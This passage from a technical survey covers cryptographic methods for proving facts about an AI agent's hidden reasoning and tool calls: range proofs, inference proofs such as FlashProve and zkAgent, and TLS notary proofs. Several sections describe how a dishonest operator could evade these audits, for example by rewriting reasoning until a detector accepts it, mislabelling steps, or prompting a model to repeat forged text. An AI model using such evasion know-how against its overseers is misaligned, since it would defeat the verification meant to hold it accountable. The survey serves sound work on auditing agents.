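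Gopalakrishna avoids hashing inside the proof by using a Pedersen commitment, $C_v = vG + rH$, where $G$ and $H$ are fixed public elements of a group and $r$ is random. Anyone can compute $904\,G - C_v$, a commitment to $904 - v$, without knowing $v$. The operator proves that both committed values lie in the permitted range using Bulletproofs, a proof system for such range claims. A 32-bit range proof was 608 bytes long and took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check on one virtual processor core. A price limit needs two range claims, and one proof covering both would be 672 bytes long by Gopalakrishna's size formula.

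The purchasing agent could use this method by storing $C_v$ in a separate leaf. The operator would open that leaf, which shows B the commitment but not the price, and attach the range proof. However, this would not guarantee that the text of step 4 contains the same price as $C_v$. The operator should either record the price only in the commitment or prove that the two prices match.

### What "the rest is consistent" can mean

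An operator that says its hidden steps are consistent with the visible ones could be making any of several claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim about the hidden steps | In the purchasing case | Work for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The record is complete and in order | There are eight steps, and both quotes come before the order | Recompute the root, check numbering and step types |
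| Numbers and fields satisfy limits | A's quote is below 905 | Check ranges |
| The text contains or lacks a pattern | The reasoning never mentions a "rebate" | Compare characters |
| Every tool call is on an allowed list | The agent only requested quotes and placed one order | Check the name of every call |
| A committed classifier passes the text | A bias detector accepts steps 3 and 6 | Run a neural network inside the proof |

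#### Completeness and order

The record is complete in this sense if the committed trace has no gaps, but the agent may still have done things it never logged. Rules about order can still be useful. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow company policies, encodes ten rules using four types of check: one action must come before another, an action must be on a list, the environment must be in a certain state, or an action is forbidden under some condition. None of these checks needs a human or a model as judge.

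The benchmark shows what a circuit for such rules would have to do, although it doesn't use zero-knowledge proofs itself. Its checker replays the run in a fresh copy of the environment, because a rule may depend on the environment's state at the time of a call. In one scenario, reducing a holding company's stake from 26% to 24% changes which action is correct. A circuit would have to carry the relevant records from step to step, and each update would add to the work of generating the proof.

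#### Text patterns

Proving that a text contains a phrase takes fairly little computation, because the operator can supply the phrase's position as a private input to the circuit. Proving that a phrase is absent requires checking every position. For a six-letter word and 80,000 characters, this takes up to 480,000 comparisons, or several seconds on the laptop above. The check is also easy to evade, since an agent can write "money back" instead of "rebate".

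Zhou built and measured a circuit that compares two texts character by character. Zhou designed it for a different purpose, to show that rerunning the declared model gives roughly the same output, without revealing either output. The circuit counts the positions where the characters match, divides by the length of the longer text and checks that the result reaches a threshold.

| Length of text | Constraints | Time to prove | Time to verify |
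|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 characters | 19,238 | 174 ms | 1.3 ms |
| 4,096 characters | about 73,000 | 750 ms | 1.3 ms |

These times are short enough for an audit, but the proof establishes very little by itself. Zhou acknowledges that it doesn't show that the second text came from the declared model. It doesn't show where the first text came from either. The threshold is the only public input in Zhou's circuit, so a prover could pass by filling both texts with the letter "a".

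The circuit could rule this out by hashing each text and comparing the result with a published commitment. For 1,024 characters, Poseidon would add about 4,000 constraints per text, but SHA-256, which Zhou's interaction log uses, would add about 460,000, or 24 times the size of the original circuit. Zhou's proof takes little computation partly because it leaves out the link to the record.

Zhou sets the threshold at 0.10 for prose because even the same model rephrases its answers from one run to the next. Outputs from different models agreed at 0.114 of positions on average across all task types, which is above that threshold, though Zhou describes it as well below. A substituted model might therefore well pass on prose tasks.

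#### Tool calls

If each permitted tool has a number, say 1, 2 and 5, the circuit can check a call $t$ with the equation

$$(t-1)(t-2)(t-5)=0,$$

because a product modulo a prime is zero only if one of its factors is. The circuit repeats this for every tool call in the trace, so it has to know which steps are tool calls. An operator that can label a payment as "reasoning" can keep it out of the check. In *Governance at the Boundary*, the environment writes the log and records who made each call, which is safer than letting the agent label its own steps.

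Jing and Qi come closest to this kind of proof for real agent traffic. Their system audits messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. After a session, the agent proves to an outside auditor how many messages of each of eight types it exchanged. The circuit checks each message's format, matches the message to exactly one type, adds it to that type's count and outputs the message's Poseidon hash.

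Jing and Qi tested circuits for 1 to 512 messages on machines with eight-core processors. Proving time grew faster than the number of messages, while checking time stayed nearly constant. They then ran eight-message sessions with three language models and reported overhead below 4.14%. Because the agent makes the proof after the conversation ends, this figure is a better measure of delays to the conversation than of the computation required.

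The design is less private than they say. They argue that the hashes are safe to publish because nobody can reverse a hash function, but the hashes have no salt and the messages are easy to guess. If every message has exactly the format they describe, a type name in a fixed wrapper, only eight messages are possible. The auditor can hash all eight and learn the type of every message in order, although it was only supposed to learn the totals. The design also fails its own formal test, in which an adversary picks two messages, receives a proof about one of them and has to tell which. The adversary can hash both messages and see which hash the proof verifies against. A secret salt for each message would prevent both attacks.

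Jing and Qi present the audit as a way to verify how many tokens an agent consumed, so that customers pay the right bill. But the circuit they describe counts messages, which vary in length, so the count doesn't show how many tokens the agent used.

#### Classifiers

The strongest claim in the table is that a particular classifier, whose weights the operator or a third party committed to beforehand, accepted the hidden text. To prove this, the circuit has to contain the classifier. NiyamAI, a 2026 system by Katkar and colleagues, takes this approach. According to Gopalakrishna, it allows a tool call only with a zero-knowledge proof that an isolated judge model ran correctly. The proof hides the judge's weights but not the data it judges. For a hidden trace, the proof would also have to hide the text, and the circuit would have to tie that text to the root.

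Proving that a language model ran correctly takes much longer than running it. *zkComposer* (2026) reports a test of zkGPT, an earlier prover, on a machine with 192 cores and 755 gigabytes of memory. Generating a response of 64 tokens took 94.55 milliseconds, and proving it took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Proofs for a small classifier would take much less time, but the classifier would probably also be less accurate.

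Trusted hardware avoids most of this overhead. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how a developer can use it to keep an agent private while proving that a publicly known guardrail checked the agent's outputs and intermediate steps. The user then has to trust the hardware's maker as well as the mathematics.

### "The reasoning was fair"

B would most like to know whether the agent treated it fairly, but no circuit can check that directly. Gopalakrishna gives the similar example of whether a message is appropriate for a client, and concludes that a system can record the inputs and output of such a judgement but cannot prove the judgement itself. Asking an outside human judge doesn't remove the difficulty, because Chiesa and colleagues prove that checks relying on outside answers cannot in general be zero-knowledge. They can be if whoever gives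 the answers also signs them.

The operator can replace the judge with a classifier, but the proof then inherits the classifier's mistakes. If a bias detector misses 10% of unfair traces, an unfair trace has a one in ten chance of getting a valid proof, even if the chance of forging a proof is one in $2^{128}$.

A dishonest operator can improve those odds by rewriting the reasoning until the detector accepts it, and only then publishing the root. If each rewrite independently has a 10% chance of passing, 22 attempts give the operator a 90% chance. As with spot checks, B can prevent this by choosing the detector only after receiving the root. B would need a different detector for next month's order, because the operator now has this one.

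The detector can also wrongly flag a fair trace. An honest operator then can't produce the proof, and B may take the missing proof as a sign of guilt. CoIn's mistaken rejections of genuine reasoning suggest that such errors could be common.

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Soundness guarantees that the proved statement is true, but not that it is the statement B had in mind. For example, the proof would still be valid if A's quote was below 905 because it left out delivery, or because A quoted in pounds and B in dollars.

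Shanto and Ramanan (2026), in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, studied how this happens when a language model operates the proof system. Their system proves the results of three statistical tests on confidential clinical data. A user types a request such as "prove my data is in KS", meaning the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and the model chooses the tool and fills in the parameters. If the model picks the wrong test, the system produces a valid proof about that test, and a user who reads only the word "verified" has no reason to suspect the mistake.

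A missing parameter can have the same effect as a wrong one. With one safeguard switched off, when a user asked about a proof without naming the test, the system treated the question as being about the accuracy of a logistic regression.

Their remedy lets the model interpret the request but not control the proof. Ordinary code on the server supplies the user's identity, looks up which test a stored job belongs to, and overrides the model's choice when it downloads or verifies a proof. Shanto and Ramanan tested this on 82 queries. With all the corrections in place, the model Qwen 3 32B completed 93% of tasks, and the corrections eliminated calls to the wrong prover. The completion rate is a rough measure because a response passed if it contained expected words such as "submitted" and no forbidden ones, whether or not the model had called the right tool.

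Human designers make similar mistakes when they turn a written policy into a predicate. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) illustrates this process with a rule that an analyst's agent may log only data marked "unclassified" or "internal". The circuit can check the marking, but somebody has to mark the data correctly first. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into fixed checks on tool calls, points out a related weakness in the VeriGuard system. VeriGuard verifies its policy code in advance, but a language model decides at run time which of the agent's data goes into which argument. A proof that the policy code ran correctly would not cover that decision.

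Some designs also hide the policy from the verifier. *AgentProof* (dvelton) is a small proof of concept in which the verifier learns only whether an agent's log complied with the hidden policy. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) proposes a standard Ethereum interface for proofs that a hidden policy permitted an action. A policy that permits everything would also yield valid proofs, so these designs are useful to B only if someone B trusts has read the policy and vouches for the commitment to it.

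When the predicate is public, B should check it before looking at the proof. A list of several thousand constraints is hard to read, but a zero-knowledge virtual machine can make the check easier. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes this approach, in which the operator commits to an ordinary program and then proves that it ran correctly. B, or an expert it hires, can read the program in a familiar programming language, though such proofs usually take more computation than those from a circuit written for one purpose.

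The operator also shouldn't be able to swap the predicate for a weaker one. In Gopalakrishna's system, a separate governance team signs every predicate with a version number, because a compromised agent that could set its own limit would choose a very high one. Each proof is also tied to one predicate, one order and a fresh random number, so the operator can't reuse an earlier proof. B and the operator share no governance team, but they could agree on the predicate in the tender documents, before either knows who will win.

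## Proving that a named model wrote the hidden reasoning

The purchasing company could still have an employee write steps 3 and 6 by hand. The text would hash correctly, and it could satisfy any predicate B and the company agreed on. An inference proof rules this out by showing that a particular model, given the preceding text, produces exactly these words.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) states the claim as $y = F(W,x,r)$. Here $y$ is the text the model wrote, $W$ is the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training), $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is a random seed that the prover didn't choose. A public commitment fixes $W$, so the prover can't switch models between proofs.

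Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the weights if they are public. If the weights are secret, the commitment shows only that every proof used the same ones, and B has to take someone's word that they belong to the model the company named.

### How an inference proof works

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by matrices of weights. Between the multiplications, the model applies steps such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and normalisation, which rescales a list to a standard size. After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks the next token.

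#### Multiplications

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. To avoid repeating them, the verifier combines all the entries of the claimed product into one number, using random weights. This number should equal $\sum_k a_k b_k$, where $a$ is a weighted sum of the first matrix's rows and $b$ is a weighted sum of the second matrix's columns. If any entry of the claimed product is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ.

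The sumcheck protocol verifies this sum by repeatedly halving the two lists. Suppose $a=(1,2,3,4)$ and $b=(5,6,7,8)$, and the prover claims the sum is 70.

1. The prover draws a line from the first half of each list to the second half. At position $X$ on these lines, $a$ becomes $(1+2X,\ 2+2X)$ and $b$ becomes $(5+2X,\ 6+2X)$. The prover multiplies and adds as before, and sends the result, $g(X)=17+28X+8X^2$.
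2. Position 0 gives the first halves and position 1 the second halves, so the verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)=17+53=70$.
3. The verifier picks a random position, say 3. The lists are now $(7,8)$ and $(11,12)$, and the prover has to show that their sum of products is $g(3)=173$.
4. They repeat this until each list is a single number.

A prover that claims 71 has to send a false $g$. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two positions, and Sable draws positions from about $2^{124}$ possibilities, so the false $g$ has a negligible chance of going undetected. Lists of 4,096 entries take 12 rounds.

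At the end, the verifier needs one number from each list. It checks the number from the weights against the commitment. The other number comes from the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so its value becomes the next claim to prove. Sable's proof works backwards in this way from the last layer to the first.

#### Softmax and normalisation

Exponentials and square roots don't reduce neatly to additions and multiplications, so most systems look them up in a table. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, uses tables of 65,536 entries, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table. Sable does this with a method called LogUp, which encodes each pair as a number and checks the following equation at a random $X$:

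$$\sum_i \frac{1}{X-a_i}=\sum_j \frac{m_j}{X-t_j}.$$

The $a_i$ are the pairs the prover used, the $t_j$ are the table's entries, and $m_j$ is the number of times the prover used entry $j$. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left with no match on the right.

The one exception is that in arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, $p$ copies of the same term add up to zero, so a prover could use a false pair exactly $p$ times undetected. This is a practical concern for long texts. Running 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times Sable's $p$. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups smaller than $p$.

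#### The choice of each token

With greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the proof has to show that no other token scored higher. It does this with the same kind of range check that showed A's quote was below 905.

Most services pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. To prove that a token was picked this way, Sable lays the probabilities end to end as segments of a line from 0 to 1. The seed determines a point on the line, and the output must be the token whose segment contains that point. Solberg derives the seed from a random number sent by the client, because a prover that chose its own seeds could keep trying new ones until it got text it liked. In the purchasing case, B could send this number with its quote.

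### Why the model has to run on whole numbers

Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, $256+1$ rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding $1+1$ first gives 258. Graphics cards order their sums differently depending on the software and on how many requests they handle at once. As Solberg points out, one changed token changes everything the model writes after it.

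Most inference proofs therefore use a quantized model, in which weights and intermediate values are whole numbers multiplied by a fixed scale. Whole-number sums are the same in any order, provided that they don't wrap around by exceeding the prime modulus. Solberg proves limits on every intermediate value to rule out wraparound.

The quantized model differs slightly from the original. On Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Quantized versions of two Qwen3 models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

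That may be an acceptable loss of quality, but an exact proof needs every token to match. If the operator used the original model and the quantized one disagreed with it at only 1% of positions, a 500-token step would have less than a 1% chance of matching at every token. The operator therefore has to run the quantized model from the start and can't switch to it when B complains. This needn't be much slower. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's software generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version.

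*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes keeping the original floating-point model and accepting any result within a proven bound on each operation's rounding error. Despite the name, it is independent of Anthropic's FlashProve.

### zkAgent: one pass over the whole transcript

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the first proof system for a complete agent run. Its main idea relies on the causal mask, the rule that each token in a language model can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model's scores after token 100 are therefore the same whether the text stops there or continues to token 512. This lets the prover put the whole transcript through the model once, after the run ends, and check at every position that the next token was chosen correctly.

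One pass over the text proves all 512 tokens by processing 512 positions. Proving each token separately would mean processing a text of one token, then two, and so on up to 512, for a total of 131,328 positions.

The shortcut also requires a suitable quantization scheme. Many schemes set their scale from the largest value in the current input, so a later token could change the rounding for earlier tokens. zkAgent's scales depend only on the weights, and an honest run always has a valid proof.

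Tool results are part of the transcript, but the model didn't write them. zkAgent attaches a separate proof to each one, showing either that a named web server sent it or that a known program computed it.

For a 512-token transcript on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, proving took 0.40 seconds per token and verification took 0.42 seconds in total. Wang and colleagues report that proving was 767 times faster and verification 10,384 times faster than with *zkGPT*, which Qu, Sun and colleagues designed to show that a provider hadn't substituted a smaller model. A real run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to verify.

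The comparison with zkGPT partly reflects the different tasks. A factor of 767 implies that zkGPT took about 307 seconds per token, whereas Solberg cites about 22 seconds for zkGPT's proof of GPT-2. zkGPT proves one token at a time, so it is probably slow here because it must reprocess the long transcript for every token.

One pass also works only if new text is only ever added at the end of the transcript. Some agent software deletes old reasoning or replaces early steps with a summary to save space. The model then reads a different text, and the prover needs another pass for it.

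### FlashProve: a model with 400 billion parameters

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve in November 2026. Chiesa and Dalal, whose work on zero-knowledge oversight and VEIL is discussed above, co-wrote the paper. FlashProve is meant to let users check that a reply came from the model they asked for, and not from a cheaper substitute or an attacker who had tampered with the server. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open 400-billion-parameter model, rather than on its own Claude models.

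The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The provider can then answer customers normally and produce the proofs later on separate machines. This keeps replies fast, but a customer may act on a false reply before finding out that no proof is coming.

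Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses one of them plus a shared expert, so only about 17 billion parameters are active per token. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese news account of the technical report, explains that FlashProve does proving work only for the experts that ran. FlashProve also proves that the model selected the right experts, without revealing which ones.

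#### Speed

On one Nvidia H100 graphics card, FlashProve takes about 223 seconds to prove a batch of 24 requests, or about 110 tokens per second. Each request has a window of 1,024 tokens, the longest the system supports. A request proved alone takes 58 seconds. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of the same model, by a system called VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. 孙 notes that VerInf ran on different hardware, a desktop machine, and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof.

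According to 孙, Anthropic's comparison showed that proving takes about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as prefill, the stage of ordinary inference in which a model reads a finished text all at once. Writing a text token by token usually takes more GPU time than reading it, so the overhead would be smaller relative to generating a long reply.

#### What each proof checks

The figure of 110 tokens per second includes every token in the window, but by default each proof checks only the output token that follows the window. It shows that this token was the model's highest-scoring choice. The batch of 24 requests therefore confirms 24 output tokens in 223 seconds.

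FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply. 孙 reports that it causes no measurable increase in proving time and checks 39.1 reply tokens per second. Solberg writes that this setting uses a looser test than greedy choice, that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a provider can cut a reply short without the proof failing. To prove that a model wrote the hidden reasoning, the operator would need at least the optional setting. With the default setting, the operator could invent a long passage and prove only that the model would have written the next word.

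#### Formal verification

Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that the team wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The proofs cover completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

The release includes two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. Lean guarantees that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem, and both verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec explains that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

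The prover has not been formally verified. This matters little for soundness, because a correct verifier rejects false claims however the prover made them. It matters more for secrecy, because a prover that reused its random masking values, for example, could leak hidden data in proofs that pass every check.

### Smaller and more specialised systems

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves every generated token by checking the finished text. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and up to 1,855 when several machines share the work. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable parts, one for each type of operation, so supporting a new model doesn't require a new proof system. NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the layers with hashes, which lets many machines work in parallel. Wang measured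 complete layers only for models narrower than GPT-2 and projects that one GPT-2 proof would take about 14 minutes.

### Hiding the weights is not hiding the text

Most inference proofs use zero knowledge to hide model weights, which providers such as Anthropic want to keep secret, but the purchasing company wants to hide the reasoning text.

FlashProve hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts. According to 孙, its verifier uses the weight commitment, the input, the output and the proof, so it must have the prompt and the part of the reply that the proof checks. It would also need any reasoning the model produced before answering. That reasoning is part of the input for every token of the answer, so a customer can't check the answer without seeing it.

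zkAgent addresses a user who distrusts the provider, including one whose own device runs the agent loop. Such a user already has the prompts it sent and the replies it received. The paper's abstract promises that the model and tools ran correctly, but it doesn't claim to hide any part of the transcript from the verifier. It calls zkAgent a SNARK, a name for short proofs that don't have to be zero-knowledge.

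Sable's proofs reveal numbers computed from the weights and the text, so they aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely, and recommends the system for auditors of open-weight models.

NanoZK can keep the prompt private, in which case an auditor sees only a hash derived from it. Wang argues that this hash hides the prompt, but the argument holds only if the prompt is hard to guess. If B knows everything in the prompt except a three-digit price, B can easily guess the rest.

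### Adding the hidden text to the proof

To prove that a committed model wrote the hidden steps, the operator would move their tokens from the public statement to the secret witness. Let $u_1,u_2,\dots$ be the tokens of steps $m_1,\dots,m_n$ in order, and let $G$ be the set of positions that the model wrote. The proof would then have to establish

$$\mathrm{Root}(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n)=C,\quad \mathrm{Com}(W)=C_W,\quad u_t=\mathrm{Next}_W(u_1,\dots,u_{t-1};r_t)\ \text{ for all } t\in G,$$

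in addition to the earlier conditions on the revealed steps and the predicate. $\mathrm{Com}(W)=C_W$ means that the weights match their commitment, and $\mathrm{Next}_W$ is the model with its decoding rule.

Hashing the trace would probably add well under 1% to the computation. Sable's proof for 16,384 tokens commits to about 600 billion numbers, while hashing an 80-kilobyte trace takes about 34 million constraints, even with SHA-256. The comparison is rough because committed numbers and constraints aren't quite the same unit.

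Different token sequences can spell the same text, and a model may continue each one differently. The operator should therefore commit to the exact token IDs as well as the text.

The verifier also needs to know that $G$ is correct. $G$ excludes instructions and tool results because the model didn't write them. If the operator could label a forged paragraph of reasoning as a tool result, the proof wouldn't check whether the model wrote it. Song's design limits this risk by processing instructions, ordinary text and tool results as separate segments, so that ordinary text can't imitate the markers between them.

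A hidden prompt is a bigger problem. If the proof shows only that the model produced the reasoning in response to some prompt, the operator can write the reasoning itself and prompt the model with "Repeat the following text word for word." The proof would be valid because the model did produce the text. B should therefore insist that the company commit to its system prompt before the tender, and that someone B trusts read it.

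#### FlashProve-Next

Song's design comes closest to proving something about hidden reasoning. It treats hidden prompts and reasoning as part of the witness, so the verifier sees only the request and the visible response. The provider commits to its standing prompts and sampling rule together with the weights, so it can't change them for one customer. In a multi-turn conversation, the provider also publishes a salted hash of the hidden history at each turn, and the next turn's proof opens that hash without revealing the history. The purchasing company would still have to prove that this history matches the leaves of its own Merkle tree.

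To save computation, Song's proof checks only random samples of the calculation. With the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. This check is enough to catch a provider that answers with a cheaper model, but B may care about a single forged sentence. Lowering the limit to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation, and a provider could still forge almost 2,000 tokens in a trace with 20,000 generated tokens. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, proving took 450 seconds in a lighter mode, where an outside source supplies the random seed for the samples. That mode limits a cheating provider's chance of success to about one in a million, compared with one in a trillion by default.

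### How long a 20,000-token trace would take

The eight-step purchasing trace could fit into 4,096 tokens. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B, which costs 6.4 cents. Published speeds give the following estimates for a long trace of 20,000 tokens.

| System and model | Published result | Longest text in that test | Estimate for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens in 398 s | 16,384 tokens | 9 minutes |
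| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens per second in batches | 1,024 tokens | 3 minutes |
| zkAgent, GPT-2 | 0.40 s per token | 512 tokens | 2.2 hours |

Sable's estimate is the most reliable because it goes only 22% beyond the tested length. It accounts for attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the length. Sable took 398 seconds for one text of 16,384 tokens but only 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens each. At the same GPU price, the estimated nine minutes would cost about 37 cents. However, the 16,384-token proof already used 72 of the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory, and the estimate doesn't include the extra computation needed to add zero knowledge.

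The FlashProve figure includes zero knowledge for the weights, but it extrapolates to almost 20 times the longest supported window and leaves out how attention's computation grows with the length of the text, so the real time would be longer. The operator can't get around the limit by cutting the trace into 20 windows, because each proof would then cover a model run without the text from earlier windows. The zkAgent figure is also hypothetical, because GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at once.

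noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a start-up called Attestable, which announced a prover with a longer window of 16,000 tokens in August 2026. Attestable labels its speed measurements alpha results.

All of these systems require the prover to have the model's weights, so a purchasing company that rents its model would have to give the provider the full text of the run, including A's price.

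## Tool results and outside judgements

An inference proof can show that a committed model wrote steps 3 and 6 given the text before them, but not that this text is genuine. Step 4 is a tool result, which the model read but didn't write. If A had quoted 950 but the purchasing company had entered 840, the model would still have compared 840 with 905 correctly, and every proof described so far would have been valid. B therefore needs evidence of where the quote came from, and zkAgent also requires such evidence for each tool result.

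### TLS transcript proofs

Suppose the agent fetched the quote from A's website over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When the connection opens, A's server identifies itself with a certificate, and the two sides agree on secret session keys. They use these keys to encrypt messages and to compute authentication tags, which reveal any tampering in transit. The purchasing company can tell from the tags that the quote came from A's server, but B can't, because the company has the same keys as the server and could have encrypted and tagged an invented quote itself.

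A TLS transcript proof, or web proof, prevents this by splitting the client's keys between the operator and a notary, as the open-source system TLSNotary does.

1. The company's agent connects to A's server with the notary's help. Each of them gets a share of the session keys that is useless alone. To the server, this looks like an ordinary connection.
2. The company and the notary encrypt the request and process the response together. They use secure multi-party computation, which lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. According to TLSNotary's *MPC-TLS*, the notary sees only encrypted data, and the company can neither build a request alone nor forge a response.
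3. The company commits to the text of the session. The notary signs this commitment, along with one to the server's identity, without seeing the text.
4. Later, the company gives B the signed commitments, the server's identity and whichever parts of the text it wants to reveal. B checks that everything matches what the notary signed.

*A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes a version of the protocol that used DEAP ("dual execution with asymmetric privacy") for its joint computation. The asymmetry is acceptable because the notary's key share is useless once the session ends, while the company's text has to stay secret.

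In the purchasing case, the company has to keep the price in the response hidden and prove in zero knowledge that it is below 905 and matches the price in step 4. The company should still reveal the part number and currency next to the price, because otherwise the hidden number could belong to a different product.

The table shows what B has to trust each party to do.

| Party | What B relies on | What happens otherwise |
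|---|---|---|
| Notary | It doesn't help the company cheat | The company can invent any response |
| A's server | It sends true data | The proof is valid but the data are false |
| Certificate authorities | They certify A's web address only for A | An impostor's server can pass for A's |
| Purchasing company | Nothing, as far as the content of a session is concerned | It can still choose which sessions to show |

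B could act as the notary itself and avoid trusting a third party, but it would have to be online when the agent fetches A's quote, before it has lost the order and has a reason to complain. A separate notary's signature can also convince verifiers who weren't present. TLSNotary (2023) suggests that a verifier can demand attestations from several notaries, so that one honest notary is enough to prevent a forgery. This works for a stored quote, which A's server can send several times, but less well for a language model's reply, which may change with each request.

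As of May 2026, PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group behind TLSNotary, planned to release a production-ready version in the second half of the year. Its roadmap also listed support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused.

### VET: proofs for every call an agent makes

A purchasing company that rents its model can't make an inference proof, but it calls the model over TLS, so a notary can attest to what the provider's server returned. This is weaker evidence than an inference proof because B has to trust that the provider ran the model it advertised. It also covers only what the provider sends, which may be a summary of the reasoning. The advantage is that the work depends on the length of the text, not the size of the model.

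Grigor and colleagues built VET for this situation. They treat the company hosting the agent as the adversary and assume that the outside services behave correctly. An Agent Identity Document (AID) describes the agent's configuration, listing the model and every tool and specifying how to verify each one. For a web service, the AID includes the server's address, the notary's public key, and hashes of the code that converts the agent's text into web requests and the responses back into text. The hash of the whole document is the agent's ID.

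In VET, a message $m$ is authentic if it appears in a valid trace $\tau$, either as one of the outputs $y^{(j)}$ or as an input to a tool. The host uses $m$ and $\tau$ to make a proof $\pi$, and the verifier checks $\pi$ against $m$ and the AID.

#### Two definitions of privacy

*Minimal disclosure* protects a particular secret $\sigma$, such as an access key or a prompt. The verifier must learn nothing about $\sigma$ from the proof that it couldn't already derive from the AID and $m$.

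*Zero knowledge* hides everything about the trace except that $m$ is valid. A simulator that receives only $m$ must produce proofs that nobody can efficiently tell from real ones. For proofs that consist of a single file, standard definitions also give the simulator some power that a real prover lacks, such as control over the hash function's outputs. Otherwise, a dishonest host could run the simulator itself and get an acceptable proof without running the agent.

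#### The composition theorem

The verifier checks each component's proof and then checks that the pieces fit together, so that, for example, the quote A's server returned is the quote the model read. Grigor and colleagues prove that if every component's proof system is complete and sound, so is the combination. Its soundness holds against the adversaries

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{A}=\mathrm{Adv}_{\mathrm{Core}}\cap\bigcap_{t}\mathrm{Adv}_{t},$$

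where $\mathrm{Adv}_{\mathrm{Core}}$ contains the adversaries that the model's proof system withstands, and $\mathrm{Adv}_t$ contains those that tool $t$'s proof system withstands. For example, if the model's proof relies on a notary and a tool's proof relies on secure hardware, the combination is secure only against a host that can corrupt neither. The argument is short. If the pieces fit together and the output is still false, at least one component's proof must be a forgery, and a trace of limited length offers only a limited number of chances to forge one.

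Hiding text makes it harder to check that the pieces of a trace fit together. If the company hides A's price in both the server's response and the next request to the model, B can't see whether the two prices are equal. Privacy in VET comes from the proofs for individual components, which don't cover the links between components. Grigor and colleagues suggest, but did not build, recursive proofs, which prove that other proofs are valid. These could hide whole segments of a trace and still show that everything fits together.

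#### How much slower the agent gets

Grigor and colleagues measured web proofs on calls to five commercial models, with requests of 500 bytes and responses of 1 kilobyte.

| Model | Direct call | With web proof, 1st message | With web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s (1.2×) | 8.86 s (1.9×) |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s (1.5×) | 7.30 s (3.4×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s (1.4×) | 6.61 s (3.7×) |
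| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.59 s (1.8×) | 6.03 s (6.7×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s (1.8×) | 5.94 s (7.9×) |

They summarise the overhead as typically under three times a direct call. That holds for short conversations and for the average over a 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was about 2.4 times. By the 32nd message, however, the overhead was above three times for four of the five models. Each request repeats the whole conversation so far, and the notary has to help encrypt all of it.

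Sessions of this length are possible because the agent opens a new connection for each message, instead of one large connection for the whole session, and prepares the next connection while the model is still answering. These changes cut the initial setup from about 9.8 seconds to 1.5 and raised the limit from six messages to at least 32. Long traces are still a problem because the notaries that Grigor and colleagues ran themselves handled 64 kilobytes in each direction per connection, so the last model call of an 80-kilobyte trace would probably not fit.

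#### The trading agent

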